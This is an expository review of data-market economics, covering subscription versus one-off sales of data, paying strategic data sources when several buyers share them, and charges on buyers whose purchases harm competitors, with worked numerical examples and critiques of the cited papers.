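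A contract could limit how many copies the seller sells, but the seller could rename the dataset or add a little noise and claim it was a different product. Buyers also have a free-rider problem. If the seller breaks its promise to all of them, each would prefer that another buyer pay for the lawsuit.

With a subscription, customers pay for one year at a time and can see how many others have subscribed. Selling more subscriptions this year lowers the price the seller can charge this year, so the seller has no reason to sell more than 45. It earns 45 × 50 = 2,250 a year, which is worth 9,000 today. Liu and colleagues show in an earlier draft that subscriptions restore the full amount only if old copies become worthless when customers stop paying. A customer who can keep using last year's data has less reason to renew.

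With subscriptions, though, the seller has to set up the service and wait for its money, so a firm that needs cash may still prefer one-off sales.

Free copying may not always weaken the seller. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025) finds that when a good is free to copy and discard, there can be several efficient ways to supply it, which can restore the bargaining power of a seller who cannot make binding promises. The outcome then depends partly on bargaining conventions. The paper does not determine what happens when buyers can resell.

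### Why consumers may gain from subscriptions

In Liu and colleagues' model, the seller decides how much to invest in quality before it sells any data, and it invests more when it expects to earn more. When a dollar next year is worth 96 cents today, a seller offering subscriptions improves the data three times as much as one that sells it outright. Better data lowers producers' costs, and consumers benefit when producers cut their prices.

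However, only half of the producers subscribe, and a subscriber whose competitor lacks the data can keep part of the cost saving as profit. With outright sales, nearly every producer eventually has the data, and competition forces them to pass the whole saving on to consumers.

Whether consumers gain more from subscriptions or outright sales depends largely on how easily they switch between products. If a 1% price increase reduces demand by 2%, consumers' total gain in the model is more than 40% higher with subscriptions. If it reduces demand by 10%, consumers do slightly better with outright sales. Producers then earn less from the data, so even a subscription seller has little reason to improve it.

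### Evidence from a data marketplace

Liu and colleagues tested the model using listings on Datarade, an online marketplace based in Germany. According to their draft, 46% of the 3,683 products in the spring 2023 sample offered a one-time purchase, and over 90% offered a subscription or usage-based payment. At most two thirds offered a subscription in the strict sense, since only 38% offered a yearly licence and 28% a monthly one. The published version covers 3,206 products from summer 2024, of which 64% offered a one-time purchase, 81% offered a licence, and about half offered both.

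The researchers infer that at least half of the providers have significant power to raise prices. They also argue that competition authorities should lean towards intervening less, because one-off sales limit a monopolist's power and the profits from subscriptions pay for better data.

The listings fit several of the model's predictions. Sellers with two rounds of venture funding were 6.5 percentage points less likely to offer a one-time purchase than sellers with one round, which is consistent with firms short of cash preferring immediate payment. Products whose information goes out of date fastest were 17 percentage points more likely to be sold this way, which also fits because data that quickly loses value has less left for later sales to erode.

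These are correlations, and the researchers say they do not establish causes. A simpler explanation for subscriptions is that customers want regular updates. The researchers excluded products updated at least daily from their test of how fast data goes out of date, but the test still included products updated weekly or monthly.

The inference about market power seems weaker still. The listings show which payment options sellers offer, but rarely the prices or how many customers choose each option. If a product is sold both by subscription and as a permanent copy, new customers can still buy permanent copies, so the subscription does little to limit how many firms have the data. In the published version, only 31% of products were available by licence alone.

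### Contracts, law and secure access

Most data contracts forbid resale. If buyers always obeyed, the seller in Ali and colleagues' example would again earn 1/2 from each of them. But one buyer who breaks the rule and sells openly is enough to bring the price down. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) identifies leakage through copying, internal sharing and misuse as the main threat to a seller's ability to keep charging. Ali and colleagues point out that smart contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically on a blockchain, can't penalize resale that happens elsewhere because they can't detect it.

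Arrow expected legal protection to help only partly. Using information tends to reveal some of it, and employees take what they know to new jobs. It is also hard to define a piece of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A reseller, like the original seller, can exploit this by altering the data slightly and calling it a new product.

Secure hardware offers another kind of protection. *NDAI Agreements* proposes that the buyer and seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read. The agents can inspect the information and negotiate a price. If they don't reach a deal, the system deletes everything, as *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains. If the hardware is secure, this addresses the disclosure paradox, but a buyer who buys the information and takes a copy away can still resell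 it.

To prevent buyers from copying the data, the seller can keep it inside a secure system and let them run their calculations there. Buyers receive only the results. When a subscription ends, the customer has no old copy to keep using, and Liu and colleagues' draft finds that subscriptions work best under this condition. Buyers can still pass on the results, which may be all that anyone wants for some uses, such as a sales forecast.

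Effective protection also brings back the problem of setting a single price. Arrow noted that the more successfully an inventor uses property rights to charge for information, the less widely people use it.

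## What happens when several buyers pay the same data source?

Contracts and secure systems can control who gets a copy of a finished dataset, but they do less to prevent free-riding on its quality. If an insurer pays a weather station to calibrate its instruments, the station's other customers get better readings too.

In *Competitive Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources*, Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues (2019) study a market in which several buyers pay the same data sources (people, firms or devices that put effort into producing data). They find that the market has either no equilibrium or infinitely many equilibria, which differ in who pays. The sources also tend to work too hard, although free-riding usually leads to too little of a shared good.

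### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Each source in the model takes one reading of something the buyers want to estimate. More effort lowers the variance of the reading, which is its average squared error. Buyers see the reading but not the effort or the variance, so they can't pay for effort directly. Instead, they compare each reading with an estimate made from the other sources' readings:

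payment = c − a × (reading − estimate from the other sources)²

Each buyer announces its c and a in advance. Suppose c is 3.5, a is 8, and the other stations' readings suggest a temperature of 20 degrees. If a station reports 20.5, the buyer pays it 3.5 − 8 × 0.5² = 1.5.

On average, the squared gap equals the variance of the source's own reading plus the variance of the estimate. The source controls only its own variance, so its most profitable effort doesn't depend on what the other sources do. Suppose that effort e gives a variance of 1/(1 + e) and costs 1 per unit. More effort increases the expected payment at the rate a/(1 + e)², so the source adds effort until this rate falls to 1, the cost of another unit. This happens when 1 + e = √a. If a is 16, the source chooses an effort of 3. The constant c has no effect on effort, because the source receives it however accurate the reading is.

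Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou developed this approach in 2015 for a single buyer, who can use it to get any level of effort and pay exactly what that effort costs. When there are two buyers, the source responds to the sum of their a's:

1 + e = √(a₁ + a₂)

Two buyers get an effort of 3 from the source whether they each set *a* at 8 or one sets it at 15 and the other at 1. In either case, both buyers receive the same reading. *Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources in Competitive Settings* (Westenbroek, Dong and colleagues, 2017) shows that a source has no reason to send a worse copy to the buyer who pays less, because adding noise would only reduce what that buyer pays.

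### Why the source only breaks even

A source takes part only if its expected payments cover its effort (its participation constraint). The model also requires each buyer's expected payment to be zero or more.

In equilibrium, the participation constraint binds, so a source's total expected payment equals the cost of its effort. If a source expected to receive 3.2 in total for effort that costs 3, at least one buyer would be paying it something, and that buyer could reduce its c slightly. The source would still make the same effort, because effort depends only on the a's, and would still be paid more than its effort costs. The buyer would pay less for the same effort, so the original contracts were not an equilibrium.

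Because the constraint applies to the total, each buyer's options depend on what the others offer. For an effort of 3, buyer 1 must pay at least 1 if buyer 2 pays 2, and 3 if buyer 2 pays nothing. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each party's options are fixed, so Westenbroek and colleagues use a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which those options can depend on the others' choices. Gérard Debreu introduced the concept in 1952, and Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) survey later work.

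### Two buyers and a reliable check

Suppose, as in the earlier example of voluntary contributions, that two buyers each lose 8/(1 + e) from inaccuracy. The best effort is then 3, and the lowest total cost is 7. Suppose first that the buyers can check the source against a reliable reference instead of other sources, so the gap depends only on the source's own error.

If buyer 2 offers c = 3.5 and a = 8, it pays 3.5 − 8/(1 + e) on average. Buyer 1 has to pay the rest of the cost of effort, so its own total cost is

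8/(1 + e) + e − [3.5 − 8/(1 + e)] = 16/(1 + e) + e − 3.5.

This is the total cost to everyone, apart from the constant 3.5. Buyer 1 therefore wants the socially optimal effort of 3, and gets it by setting its own a to 8. Buyer 2 reasons the same way, so the price of anarchy is 1.

With voluntary contributions, buyer 1 gained by contributing less because buyer 2's contribution stayed the same. Here, buyer 2's payment depends on quality, so if buyer 1 lets effort fall to 1.83, buyer 2's expected payment falls from 1.50 to 0.67. Buyer 1 has to pay the remaining 1.16, and its total cost rises from 3.50 to 3.99. Each buyer's a is 8, which equals its own benefit from reducing variance by one unit, so a works much like a Lindahl price.

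The equilibrium does not determine how the buyers divide the cost. Their c's must add up to 7, and each must be at least 2 to keep that buyer's expected payment from being negative. Any such pair is an equilibrium, including these three:

| c₁ and c₂ | Buyer 1 pays | Buyer 2 pays | Buyer 1's total cost | Buyer 2's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
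| 5 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Westenbroek and colleagues prove that if sources' effort has no upper limit and at least one source sells to more than one buyer, there are either infinitely many generalized Nash equilibria or none. If every source sells to only one buyer, there is at most one equilibrium.

They also state that effort is the same in every equilibrium. This holds when all the buyers pay something, but it can fail when one pays nothing. Their proof leaves out the requirement that payments not be negative, and they only check afterwards that the solutions satisfy it. The proof therefore misses equilibria in which that requirement affects a buyer's choice.

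For example, suppose buyer 1 sets a = 8 and buyer 2 sets a = 20, with c = 3.78. Effort is then √28 − 1 ≈ 4.29, and buyer 2 pays nothing on average. Buyer 2 doesn't want less effort, because the extra accuracy is free, or more, because it would have to start paying. Buyer 1 would like to pay less, but if it let effort fall, the source would owe buyer 2 money and buyer 1 would have to make up the difference. The contracts are therefore an equilibrium, with a total cost of about 7.32 instead of 7.

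### Why checking sources against each other leads to too much effort

Buyers often have no reliable reference for checking a source's data, so the payment rule uses the other sources' readings instead. This means the accuracy of one source affects what buyers pay the others.

Suppose there are three sources, and each buyer compares each source's reading with the plain average of the other two. A quarter of each source's variance carries over into that average. If buyer 1 induces source 1 to be more accurate, buyer 1's estimate improves, which is worth 8 per unit of variance removed. Buyer 2 also pays source 1 more, at the rate a₂, because source 1's reading tends to be closer to the average of the other two. Buyer 2 pays sources 2 and 3 more as well, at the rate a₂/4 each, because it now compares them with a more accurate average.

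Since the sources need only a certain total, buyer 1 can cut its own payments by whatever buyer 2 adds. Buyer 1's gain per unit of variance is therefore 8 + a₂ + a₂/2. Effort depends on a₁ + a₂, so buyer 1 chooses a₁ to make the two equal:

a₁ + a₂ = 8 + a₂ + a₂/2, or a₁ = 8 + a₂/2.

The same holds for buyer 2, so both set a at 16. Effort is √32 − 1 ≈ 4.66 instead of 3, and the total cost per source is about 7.49 instead of 7.

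When buyer 2 pays sources 2 and 3 more, buyer 1 gains but the market as a whole does not, because part of the bill only moves from one buyer to the other. The effort spent on moving it is still a real cost. The total cost was also 7.49 with voluntary contributions, but in that case the cause was too little effort, at 1.83.

Westenbroek and colleagues give the general condition for buyer b's choice of a for source s:

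a = γ + the sum of a′ × ξ over all other buyers and all other sources

Here γ is buyer b's own benefit per unit of variance removed, and a′ is what another buyer sets for another source. The coupling term ξ is the share of source s's variance that carries over into the estimate used to check that other source. With N sources and plain averages, ξ is 1/(N − 1)². If M identical buyers each have a γ of 8, the condition becomes

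a = 8 + a(M − 1)/(N − 1), which gives a = 8(N − 1)/(N − M).

The following figures are an illustration of this formula, not results from the paper:

| Buyers | Sources | Each buyer's a | Effort | Optimal effort | Cost per source | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 4.66 | 3 | 7.49 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 10.67 | 3.62 | 3 | 7.08 | 7 |
| 2 | 11 | 8.89 | 3.22 | 3 | 7.01 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 80 | 27.28 | 7.94 | 30.11 | 16.89 |

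With two buyers and eleven sources, the waste nearly disappears because each source has little influence on the average. With ten buyers and eleven sources, total cost is 78% above the optimum. Coupling is therefore mainly a problem when there are few sources per buyer. It could also matter in a larger market if buyers' estimates depend heavily on a few sources, such as the only weather station in a remote valley.

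Westenbroek and colleagues prove that an equilibrium is efficient only if every coupling term is zero, and that this never happens when buyers use linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent in several dimensions. The 2017 paper gives an example with two buyers and two sources, one fixed at position 1 on a line and the other anywhere from −1 to 1. As the second source moves from −1 towards 1, the price of anarchy rises from 1 towards infinity. The efficient case at −1 is unusual because the formula then ignores the other source's reading, and the 2019 paper treats payments in such cases as undefined.

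The 2017 paper attributes the excess effort to buyers ignoring how their better estimates hurt competitors. Its equations point instead to the coupling of payments. In the example above, effort is too high even though the buyers don't compete. If payments are uncoupled, effort is optimal even when buyers do compete, because each buyer's γ already subtracts the harm it suffers from its competitors' accuracy.

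### When the bidding never settles

With two sources, each buyer checks one directly against the other, and the formula becomes a₁ = 8 + a₂ and a₂ = 8 + a₁. Each buyer wants its a to be 8 higher than the other's, which is impossible, so no equilibrium exists. With plain averages, there is no equilibrium whenever there are at least as many buyers as sources.

As long as buyers want enough data for the sources to take part, whether an equilibrium exists depends only on the coupling terms, and therefore on how buyers calculate the payments. The value of the data has no effect. If each buyer's benefit were 800 instead of 8, the two conditions would still contradict each other.

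In practice, each source's effort is limited. Westenbroek and colleagues show that when every source has a maximum effort, an equilibrium always exists, and there are again infinitely many. These equilibria can be very wasteful. In the example with two buyers and two sources, if the maximum is 10, the buyers drive both sources to 10, at a cost of about 11.45 per source instead of 7. Different equilibria can also involve different levels of effort.

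One way to avoid coupling is for each source to sell to only one buyer, which Westenbroek and colleagues show is efficient for that assignment of sources to buyers. But the buyers then can't share data, which is the main advantage of a non-rivalrous good. With a separate source for each of the two buyers, the total cost would be about 9.31, as it was earlier for rivalrous data. Sharing the sources costs less, even with the coupled payments in the three-source example.

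### Can a stricter definition pick one outcome?

When a game has many equilibria, economists often add a further requirement to try to single one out. Wadhwa and Dong tested two common requirements on a wider class of payment rules. Each payment in this class is a constant c plus some function of a and the observed data, and money enters each party's costs or gains one for one. The rule must also give each source a single best effort, whatever the other sources do. The class includes the squared-gap rule and a rule that uses questions the buyer already knows the answers to.

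The participation constraint binds throughout this class, for the same reason as before. Shifting part of c from one buyer to another in any equilibrium gives a new equilibrium, as long as the total stays the same and no buyer's expected payment becomes negative.

One requirement is that the contracts form a variational equilibrium. This means that for any permitted change to the contracts, if we add up how much each buyer's cost changes because of the change in its own contract, the sum is never negative. Moving one dollar of the bill from buyer 1 to buyer 2 lowers buyer 1's cost by a dollar and raises buyer 2's by a dollar, so the sum is zero. The requirement therefore doesn't determine how the buyers divide the bill. Wadhwa and Dong prove that if one equilibrium meets it, so does every other equilibrium with the same a's.

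The other requirement uses shadow prices. A buyer's shadow price is how much it would save, per unit, if the shared constraint were loosened slightly. A normalized equilibrium requires these prices to be in a fixed ratio, such as one to one. If the source accepted slightly less, any buyer who pays something could keep the whole reduction, whether it was paying 2.90 or 0.10, so its shadow price is 1. Every equilibrium in which all the buyers pay something therefore meets the requirement if the ratio is one to one, but none does if the ratio is different. In that case, any normalized equilibrium must have a buyer who pays nothing.

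*A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012) compares equal shadow prices to a uniform price in an auction. Equal shadow prices mean that each buyer would save the same amount if the source accepted slightly less, but they don't require buyers to pay equal amounts.

Even a requirement that did select one outcome might not select a good one. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) studies games in which players divide a limited resource. In the worst case, generalized Nash and variational equilibria both have an efficiency of zero, meaning that they achieve almost none of the possible benefit, and in the best case they achieve all of it. A limited resource is rivalrous, so the result does not apply directly to data, but it does show that a variational equilibrium can be inefficient.

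Wadhwa and Dong conclude that changing the payment contracts is unlikely to produce a unique equilibrium, and that economists need different models or new equilibrium concepts. This seems too pessimistic about contracts, because the proof depends on each buyer being free to choose its own c. If a platform required every buyer to pay the same share of each source's cost, buyers would lose that freedom and the theorem would not apply, though such a rule might have other problems.

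### How data differs from other shared agents

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies a similar problem, in which several parties, called principals, try to influence the same agent without seeing what it does. In one example, several levels of government tax the same firm and also want to influence its behaviour, for instance by encouraging it to pollute less.

Each principal can design its offer in two steps. It first cancels out what the others have offered, then chooses the total incentive it wants the agent to face. In equilibrium, all the principals must be content with the same total. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average payment, there is an equilibrium in which the agent does what is best for the principals as a group. But how the principals divide the gains is almost completely undetermined.

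These results are for the example with one source and a reliable check. The split of the cost among buyers can be left undetermined whenever several parties pay one agent and only the total matters to the agent, so this is not specific to data or to the squared-gap rule. Laussel and Le Breton (1998), in *Efficient private production of public goods under common agency*, study a related case in which several users of a public good each offer a contract to the firm that produces it.

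Having several sources couples the payments, because buyers can check one source's readings against another's. Prat and Rustichini analyse games with many principals and many agents, and find a kind of inefficiency that does not occur when there is only one principal or only one agent. The data market fits this pattern. A single buyer can check sources against each other without causing waste, because there is no other buyer to shift costs to. Two buyers with one source have no other readings to check it against, so this coupling does not arise.

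Bernheim and Whinston also show when hidden effort is too low. If the agent dislikes risk, stronger incentives require higher average pay to compensate for the added risk. Under certain conditions, each of J principals then weighs only 1/J of the benefit of more effort against the full increase in pay, so the agent does too little. Westenbroek and colleagues assume that sources are risk-neutral, so this effect does not arise in their model. If sources disliked risk and payments were coupled, the two effects would change effort in opposite directions, and neither paper determines which would be stronger.

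### What if buyers can't fine a source?

Under the squared-gap rule, a source has to pay the buyer whenever the penalty is larger than c. In the example with a reliable check, c is 3.5, a is 8 and the typical error is 0.5. If errors follow a normal distribution, the source has to pay about 19% of the time. The model allows this because it requires payments to be non-negative only on average. A company might accept such a contract, but a person labelling images for a few dollars probably wouldn't.

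Limits on negative payments, where the seller pays the buyers, can change the results considerably. In *Robust Contracts in Common Agency*, Marku, Ocampo and Tondji (2022) study investors who fund projects run by the same manager. The investors don't know everything the manager could do, and they plan for the worst case. If there is no limit on what the manager can owe, the manager pays the investors a fixed amount and keeps all the output, which makes the outcome efficient.

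If the investors' combined payments can't be negative, competing investors leave the manager a smaller share of the output than cooperating investors would, and the total gain is lower. If each investor's payment separately can't be negative, competing investors leave the manager a larger share than cooperating investors would, and competition produces the better result.

*Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) finds something similar in lobbying, where interest groups pay a policymaker whose effort makes a reform more likely. Without limits on payments, the outcome is efficient, but the policymaker has to pay the groups the reform hurts. If payments can't be negative, the only equilibrium is inefficient.

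This suggests that the infinite number of equilibria in the data model may depend on buyers being able to fine sources. If buyers could motivate sources only with rewards, a source would probably earn more than the cost of its effort. The participation constraint would no longer bind, so one buyer could cut its payment without another having to make up the difference. This might settle how the buyers divide the cost, but also lead sources to put in less effort.

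### Does it matter who pays?

In the example with a reliable check, every equilibrium in which both buyers pay something has the same effort and total cost. These equilibria differ only in how the buyers split that cost. Who pays does not affect the social optimum, so these differences create no waste. Similarly, if a seller would accept any price above $200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to $250,000, they could agree on many prices, but that does not make the sale inefficient.

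The buyers may struggle to reach one of the equilibria because each would rather be the one who pays nothing. If both offer the free-rider's contract from the table, with c = 2 and a = 8, the source expects to receive nothing for effort that costs it 3, so it declines. Each buyer then loses at least 8, when together they could have paid 3 to reduce their losses to 2 each. If both offer to pay the full cost, with c = 5, the source receives 6 for effort that costs it 3. The buyers overpay, but this only transfers money to the source.

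In equilibrium, the buyers' offers are already consistent with each other, but the model doesn't explain how buyers arrive at them. Buyers who negotiate openly could probably agree on how to divide the payment, but competitors may be unable or unwilling to negotiate. Bernheim and Whinston note that the law can forbid firms in the same industry from cooperating explicitly.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

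Westenbroek and colleagues assume that each buyer knows how effort affects every source's accuracy and how every other buyer will process the data. They acknowledge that the second assumption is strong, since competitors are unlikely to share their methods. This assumption contributes to the excess effort, because buyer 1 pushes source 1 harder partly to increase what buyer 2 pays the other sources. If buyer 1 doesn't know how buyer 2 calculates its payments, it has less reason to do this. But it also can't tell how much it must pay for the sources to take part, so the buyers are more likely to make incompatible offers.

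The main version of the model also assumes that every buyer receives every reading, including a buyer who pays nothing on average. Westenbroek and colleagues relax this by letting each source serve only some of the buyers, but they fix in advance which buyers those are. In a real market, a source could refuse to supply a buyer who paid less than some minimum. If the source in the example could insist on at least 1 from each buyer, buyer 1's share of the 3 would have to be between 1 and 2. There would still be infinitely many equilibria, but none would involve complete free-riding.

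Sources in the model choose how much effort to make but can't invent their readings. If they could, all three sources might agree to report the same made-up number. Every gap would then be zero, and each source would collect the full c for no effort. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) allows sources to fabricate data or collect less than they promised. In its model, a trusted broker sets the prices and pays the sources, and the buyers don't act strategically, so they don't compete over who pays.

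## What happens when one buyer's data purchase harms another buyer?

One buyer's purchase can help other buyers, as with the shared weather station, but it can also harm them. If one of two competing retailers buys a better forecast of demand, the other may lose customers, and the first retailer doesn't pay for that harm.

Such data, like the trading forecast described earlier, loses value as more competitors get it. But real data markets usually don't guarantee a buyer exclusive ownership, as *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* points out.

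### Why a seller may make its data worse

*A monopolistic market for information* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1986) studies a monopolist who sells information about a share to investors. If thousands of investors buy an exact forecast, their trades push the price towards the forecast value. Investors who bought nothing can then free-ride by inferring the forecast from the price. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) had already shown that nobody would pay for information if prices revealed it completely.

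Admati and Pfleiderer found that the monopolist should sell to every investor but limit the precision of the data. It can do this by adding a separate random error to each copy. Investors who trust their copies less trade more cautiously, so the price reveals less of the data.

How much error the seller should add depends on how much other trading there is to hide the information. People also trade for reasons unrelated to a share's value, such as needing cash. If these trades are independent, they mostly cancel out. With 10,000 people who each buy or sell one share at random, the imbalance is typically about 100 shares, or 0.01 per person. García and Urošević (2011) argue in *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* that the seller in such a market should offer newsletters with the lowest possible precision. They note that this fits earlier studies that found little information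 in real investment newsletters, though a simpler explanation is that the newsletters' writers didn't know much.

These results assume that investors ignore their own effect on the price. In *Open data and financial market quality*, traders take that effect into account, and a monopolist sells its information about an asset's value to only one of them. With two or more sellers, every trader gets the data, because an extra copy costs nothing to make and, although selling it reduces the value of all the copies, each seller bears only part of that loss.

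The harm also depends on how the buyers compete. *Information Sale and Competition* (Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) models a monopolist who sells demand forecasts to competing firms. If the firms choose how much to produce, a forecast of high demand leads them all to expand, which lowers the price they receive. The seller may then restrict sales or make the forecasts less accurate. If the firms choose prices instead, the same forecast leads them all to charge more, which helps each of them, so the seller offers its most accurate forecast to everyone. In the model of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, price competition wipes out the gain once both producers have the data.

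### Buyers who ignore the harm they cause

Hossain and Chen take the sellers' prices as fixed and study what buyers do. Each of n buyers can purchase any combination of datasets, and no seller can refuse. Buyer i's utility is

uᵢ = gᵢ − (eᵢ₁ + eᵢ₂ + … + eᵢₙ) − Tᵢ,

where the sum leaves out buyer i itself. Here gᵢ is the value of buyer i's data minus its price, and eᵢⱼ is the harm that buyer j's purchase does to buyer i. Tᵢ is a charge by the platform, which is zero for now. The units are such that gᵢ is at most 1 and each buyer does at most 1 of harm in total.

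In the main version of the model, eᵢⱼ depends only on what buyer j purchases, so buyer i can't reduce it, even by staying out of the market. Buyer i therefore chooses whatever gives it the largest gᵢ. This choice is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

Suppose there are ten buyers and ten datasets. Each buyer has a different favourite dataset, and gains 1 from it and 0.99 from any other. When a buyer takes its favourite, each of the other nine loses 1/9, but they lose nothing if it takes another dataset.

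Each of the ten buyers takes its favourite dataset to gain an extra 0.01. But each of the other nine buyers' purchases reduces its payoff by 1/9, so it loses 1 in total and ends with zero. If they had all taken another dataset, each would have ended with 0.99. Together they are 9.9 worse off, and with n buyers this gap can come arbitrarily close to n.

### A charge that adds up to zero

Hossain and Chen propose that the platform charge each buyer

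Tᵢ = α × (harm buyer i causes − harm buyer i suffers),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the platform chooses. If one of two buyers causes 0.6 of harm and suffers 0.2, then with α = 1 it pays 0.4 and the other receives 0.4. The charges always add up to zero, because each harm appears once as a payment by the buyer who causes it and once as compensation to the buyer who suffers it.

The compensation doesn't depend on a buyer's own purchase, so it doesn't affect the buyer's choice. Each buyer now maximises its own gain minus α times the harm it causes. If α is 1, this equals the buyer's contribution to the buyers' total utility, so their separate choices maximise that total. In the ten-buyer example, a much smaller charge is enough. The favourite dataset is worth 1 − α after the charge and the others are worth 0.99, so buyers switch when α exceeds 0.01.

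For a general limit on the loss, compare what a buyer chooses with what it would do at the optimum. Let v be the extra gain to the buyer from its own choice and h the extra harm to others. The buyer prefers its own choice only if v is at least αh. The resulting loss is therefore

h − v ≤ h − αh = (1 − α)h ≤ 1 − α,

since h is at most 1. Adding this up over all the buyers gives a maximum loss of n(1 − α). With ten buyers and α = 0.6, the limit is 4.

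The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose each of the ten buyers can take either a single dataset that is worth 0.39 and harms nobody, or a pair of datasets that is worth 1 and causes total harm of 1. With α = 0.6, the pair is worth 0.4 after the charge, slightly more than the single dataset, so everyone buys the pair and ends with zero. The loss is the 3.9 they would have had in total from the single datasets.

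### What the platform has to know

The platform needs to predict how much each possible purchase would harm every other buyer, though it doesn't need to know what the data is worth to the purchaser. With ten buyers and 20 datasets, there are 90 ways to pair a purchaser with another buyer who could be harmed, and over a million combinations of datasets. Hossain and Chen suggest using machine learning to estimate the harm.

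Prediction errors add a second term to the limit on the loss. For each ordered pair of buyers, this term measures how much the error can vary from one purchase to another. An error can change buyers' choices only if it makes one purchase look more or less harmful than another. If the platform overstates the harm between two buyers by 0.1 whatever they buy, some money goes to the wrong buyer, but nobody's choice changes.

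Asking buyers about the harm is risky, because a buyer that exaggerates its losses receives more compensation. Hossain and Chen leave open how to get honest answers. A buyer facing a large charge might also deal with the seller outside the platform.

The charge resembles the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments used in auctions, in which each bidder pays for the loss its participation causes others. Hossain and Chen point out that a platform running such an auction decides who gets what, whereas here buyers can buy anything at the posted price.

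Buyers may also have to use data before they know what it is worth to them. Hossain and Chen prove that when buyers learn by trial and error, the average loss per round is at most twice the earlier limit, plus the loss from buyers' mistakes while learning. They suggest that the platform start with a small α and raise it as buyers gain experience.

The paper also simulates a market with 57 buyers and 177 sellers, using product categories from Amazon's data marketplace. Setting α at 0.6 achieved most of the possible improvement without making the outcome too sensitive to prediction errors. But the simulation draws the gains and harms at random, so it provides little evidence of how large the problem is in a real market.

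### When the harm depends on both purchases

Suppose two firms in the same industry buy data on potential customers. If they buy the same data, they pursue the same people and cut into each other's profits, which they may avoid by buying different data. The harm now depends on what both firms buy, so neither has a dominant strategy.

The market may not even have an equilibrium. Suppose two buyers each gain 1 from either of two datasets. Buyer 1 loses 1 if both choose the same dataset, and buyer 2 loses 1 if they choose different ones. Whatever they choose, one of them can gain 1 by switching datasets.

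Setting α to 1 doesn't help. Each buyer then pays for all the harm it causes and receives full compensation for the harm it suffers, so it has no reason to avoid being harmed. In the example, the buyers only swap roles, with buyer 1 now wanting to protect buyer 2 by choosing the same dataset and buyer 2 wanting to protect buyer 1 by choosing a different one.

With α = 0.5, each buyer bears half the harm it causes and half the harm it suffers. Both buyers in the example then end with 0.5 whatever they choose, so neither has a reason to switch. An equilibrium always exists at this setting if the predictions are accurate. The proof uses a score equal to the sum of all buyers' gains minus half the total harm. Whenever a buyer switches to a purchase it prefers, this score rises by exactly as much as the buyer's own utility. There are finitely many combinations of purchases, so the switching must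 eventually stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

The combination with the highest score is an equilibrium, but the score leaves out half of the harm, so the combination's total utility can fall short of the optimum by as much as n/2. Hossain and Chen call a value of α close to 0.5 a "silver bullet" because it works reasonably well in both versions of the model. That term seems too strong for the simpler version, where a higher α gives a better guarantee if the predictions are good.

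### Competitors who swap data

Firms can also exchange data without paying for it. This makes their predictions more accurate but also helps their competitors. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) study when such an exchange can last.

In one model, each firm can share any fraction of its data with each of the others. A firm's market share rises with its own accuracy and falls with its competitors' accuracy. An exchange is core-stable if no group of firms can leave, share data only among themselves, and give every member a larger market share. Firms that leave must assume the worst response, which is that the remaining firms share all their data with one another.

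Suppose first that all customers choose the most accurate firm, and that firms tied for first split the market equally. There are three firms with one unit of data each, and a firm's accuracy is the amount of data it receives from the others. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. But firms 1 and 2 can do better by sharing only with each other, because each then gets half.

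The exchange between firms 1 and 2 is stable. Firm 3 could offer its data to firm 1, but it would want some customers in return. To get any, it would have to match firm 1's accuracy, and then firm 1 would get no more than the half of the customers it already has.

Tang and colleagues prove that a stable exchange always exists with customers like these, however many firms there are. For a group to gain by leaving, its members must all tie for first place, and they must at least match the outsiders when the outsiders pool their data. To construct a stable exchange, Tang and colleagues consider the groups that can meet both conditions and choose the one that gives each member the largest market share, or the largest such group if there is a tie. Its members share data in the way that gives them the highest common accuracy, while the outsiders share everything with one another.

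No group can now gain by leaving. If the group included a chosen firm, it would have to offer that firm a larger market share than any group can provide. If it consisted only of outsiders, it could at best tie with the chosen group. The two groups could then combine into a larger one without reducing anyone's market share, which is impossible because the chosen group was already the largest. If no group meets the conditions, every exchange is stable.

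### Why less decisive customers make swaps unstable

In practice, some customers stay with a less accurate firm because of its brand or because they like using its product. Suppose market share is proportional to accuracy. Firm 3 can now offer firm 1 all its data in return for a tenth of firm 1's. If firm 1 leaves firm 2 and accepts, the accuracies of firms 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and 0.1. Firm 1's share rises from 50% to about 91%, and firm 3's rises from zero to about 9%.

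No exchange among these three firms is stable. Under any exchange, the two firms with the smallest shares have at most two thirds of the market between them. If they leave together, the third firm receives no data and loses all its customers. The two can then divide the whole market in any ratio by adjusting how much data each gives the other, so both can gain.

The example exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the data each firm already has. If a firm's own data counted as much as the data it receives, two firms that left a full exchange to share only with each other would each have an accuracy of 2, and the remaining firm would have an accuracy of 1. The two firms would each get 40% of the market, which is still more than the one-third they would get in the full exchange.

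Tang and colleagues find that when there are many firms and market shares are proportional to accuracy, a group that leaves a full exchange can raise each member's share by up to about 21%. The gain is largest when the group contains about 71% of the firms. If shares are proportional to the square of accuracy, the largest gain is about 33%. In their symmetric model, firms have at least as much reason to leave any other exchange.

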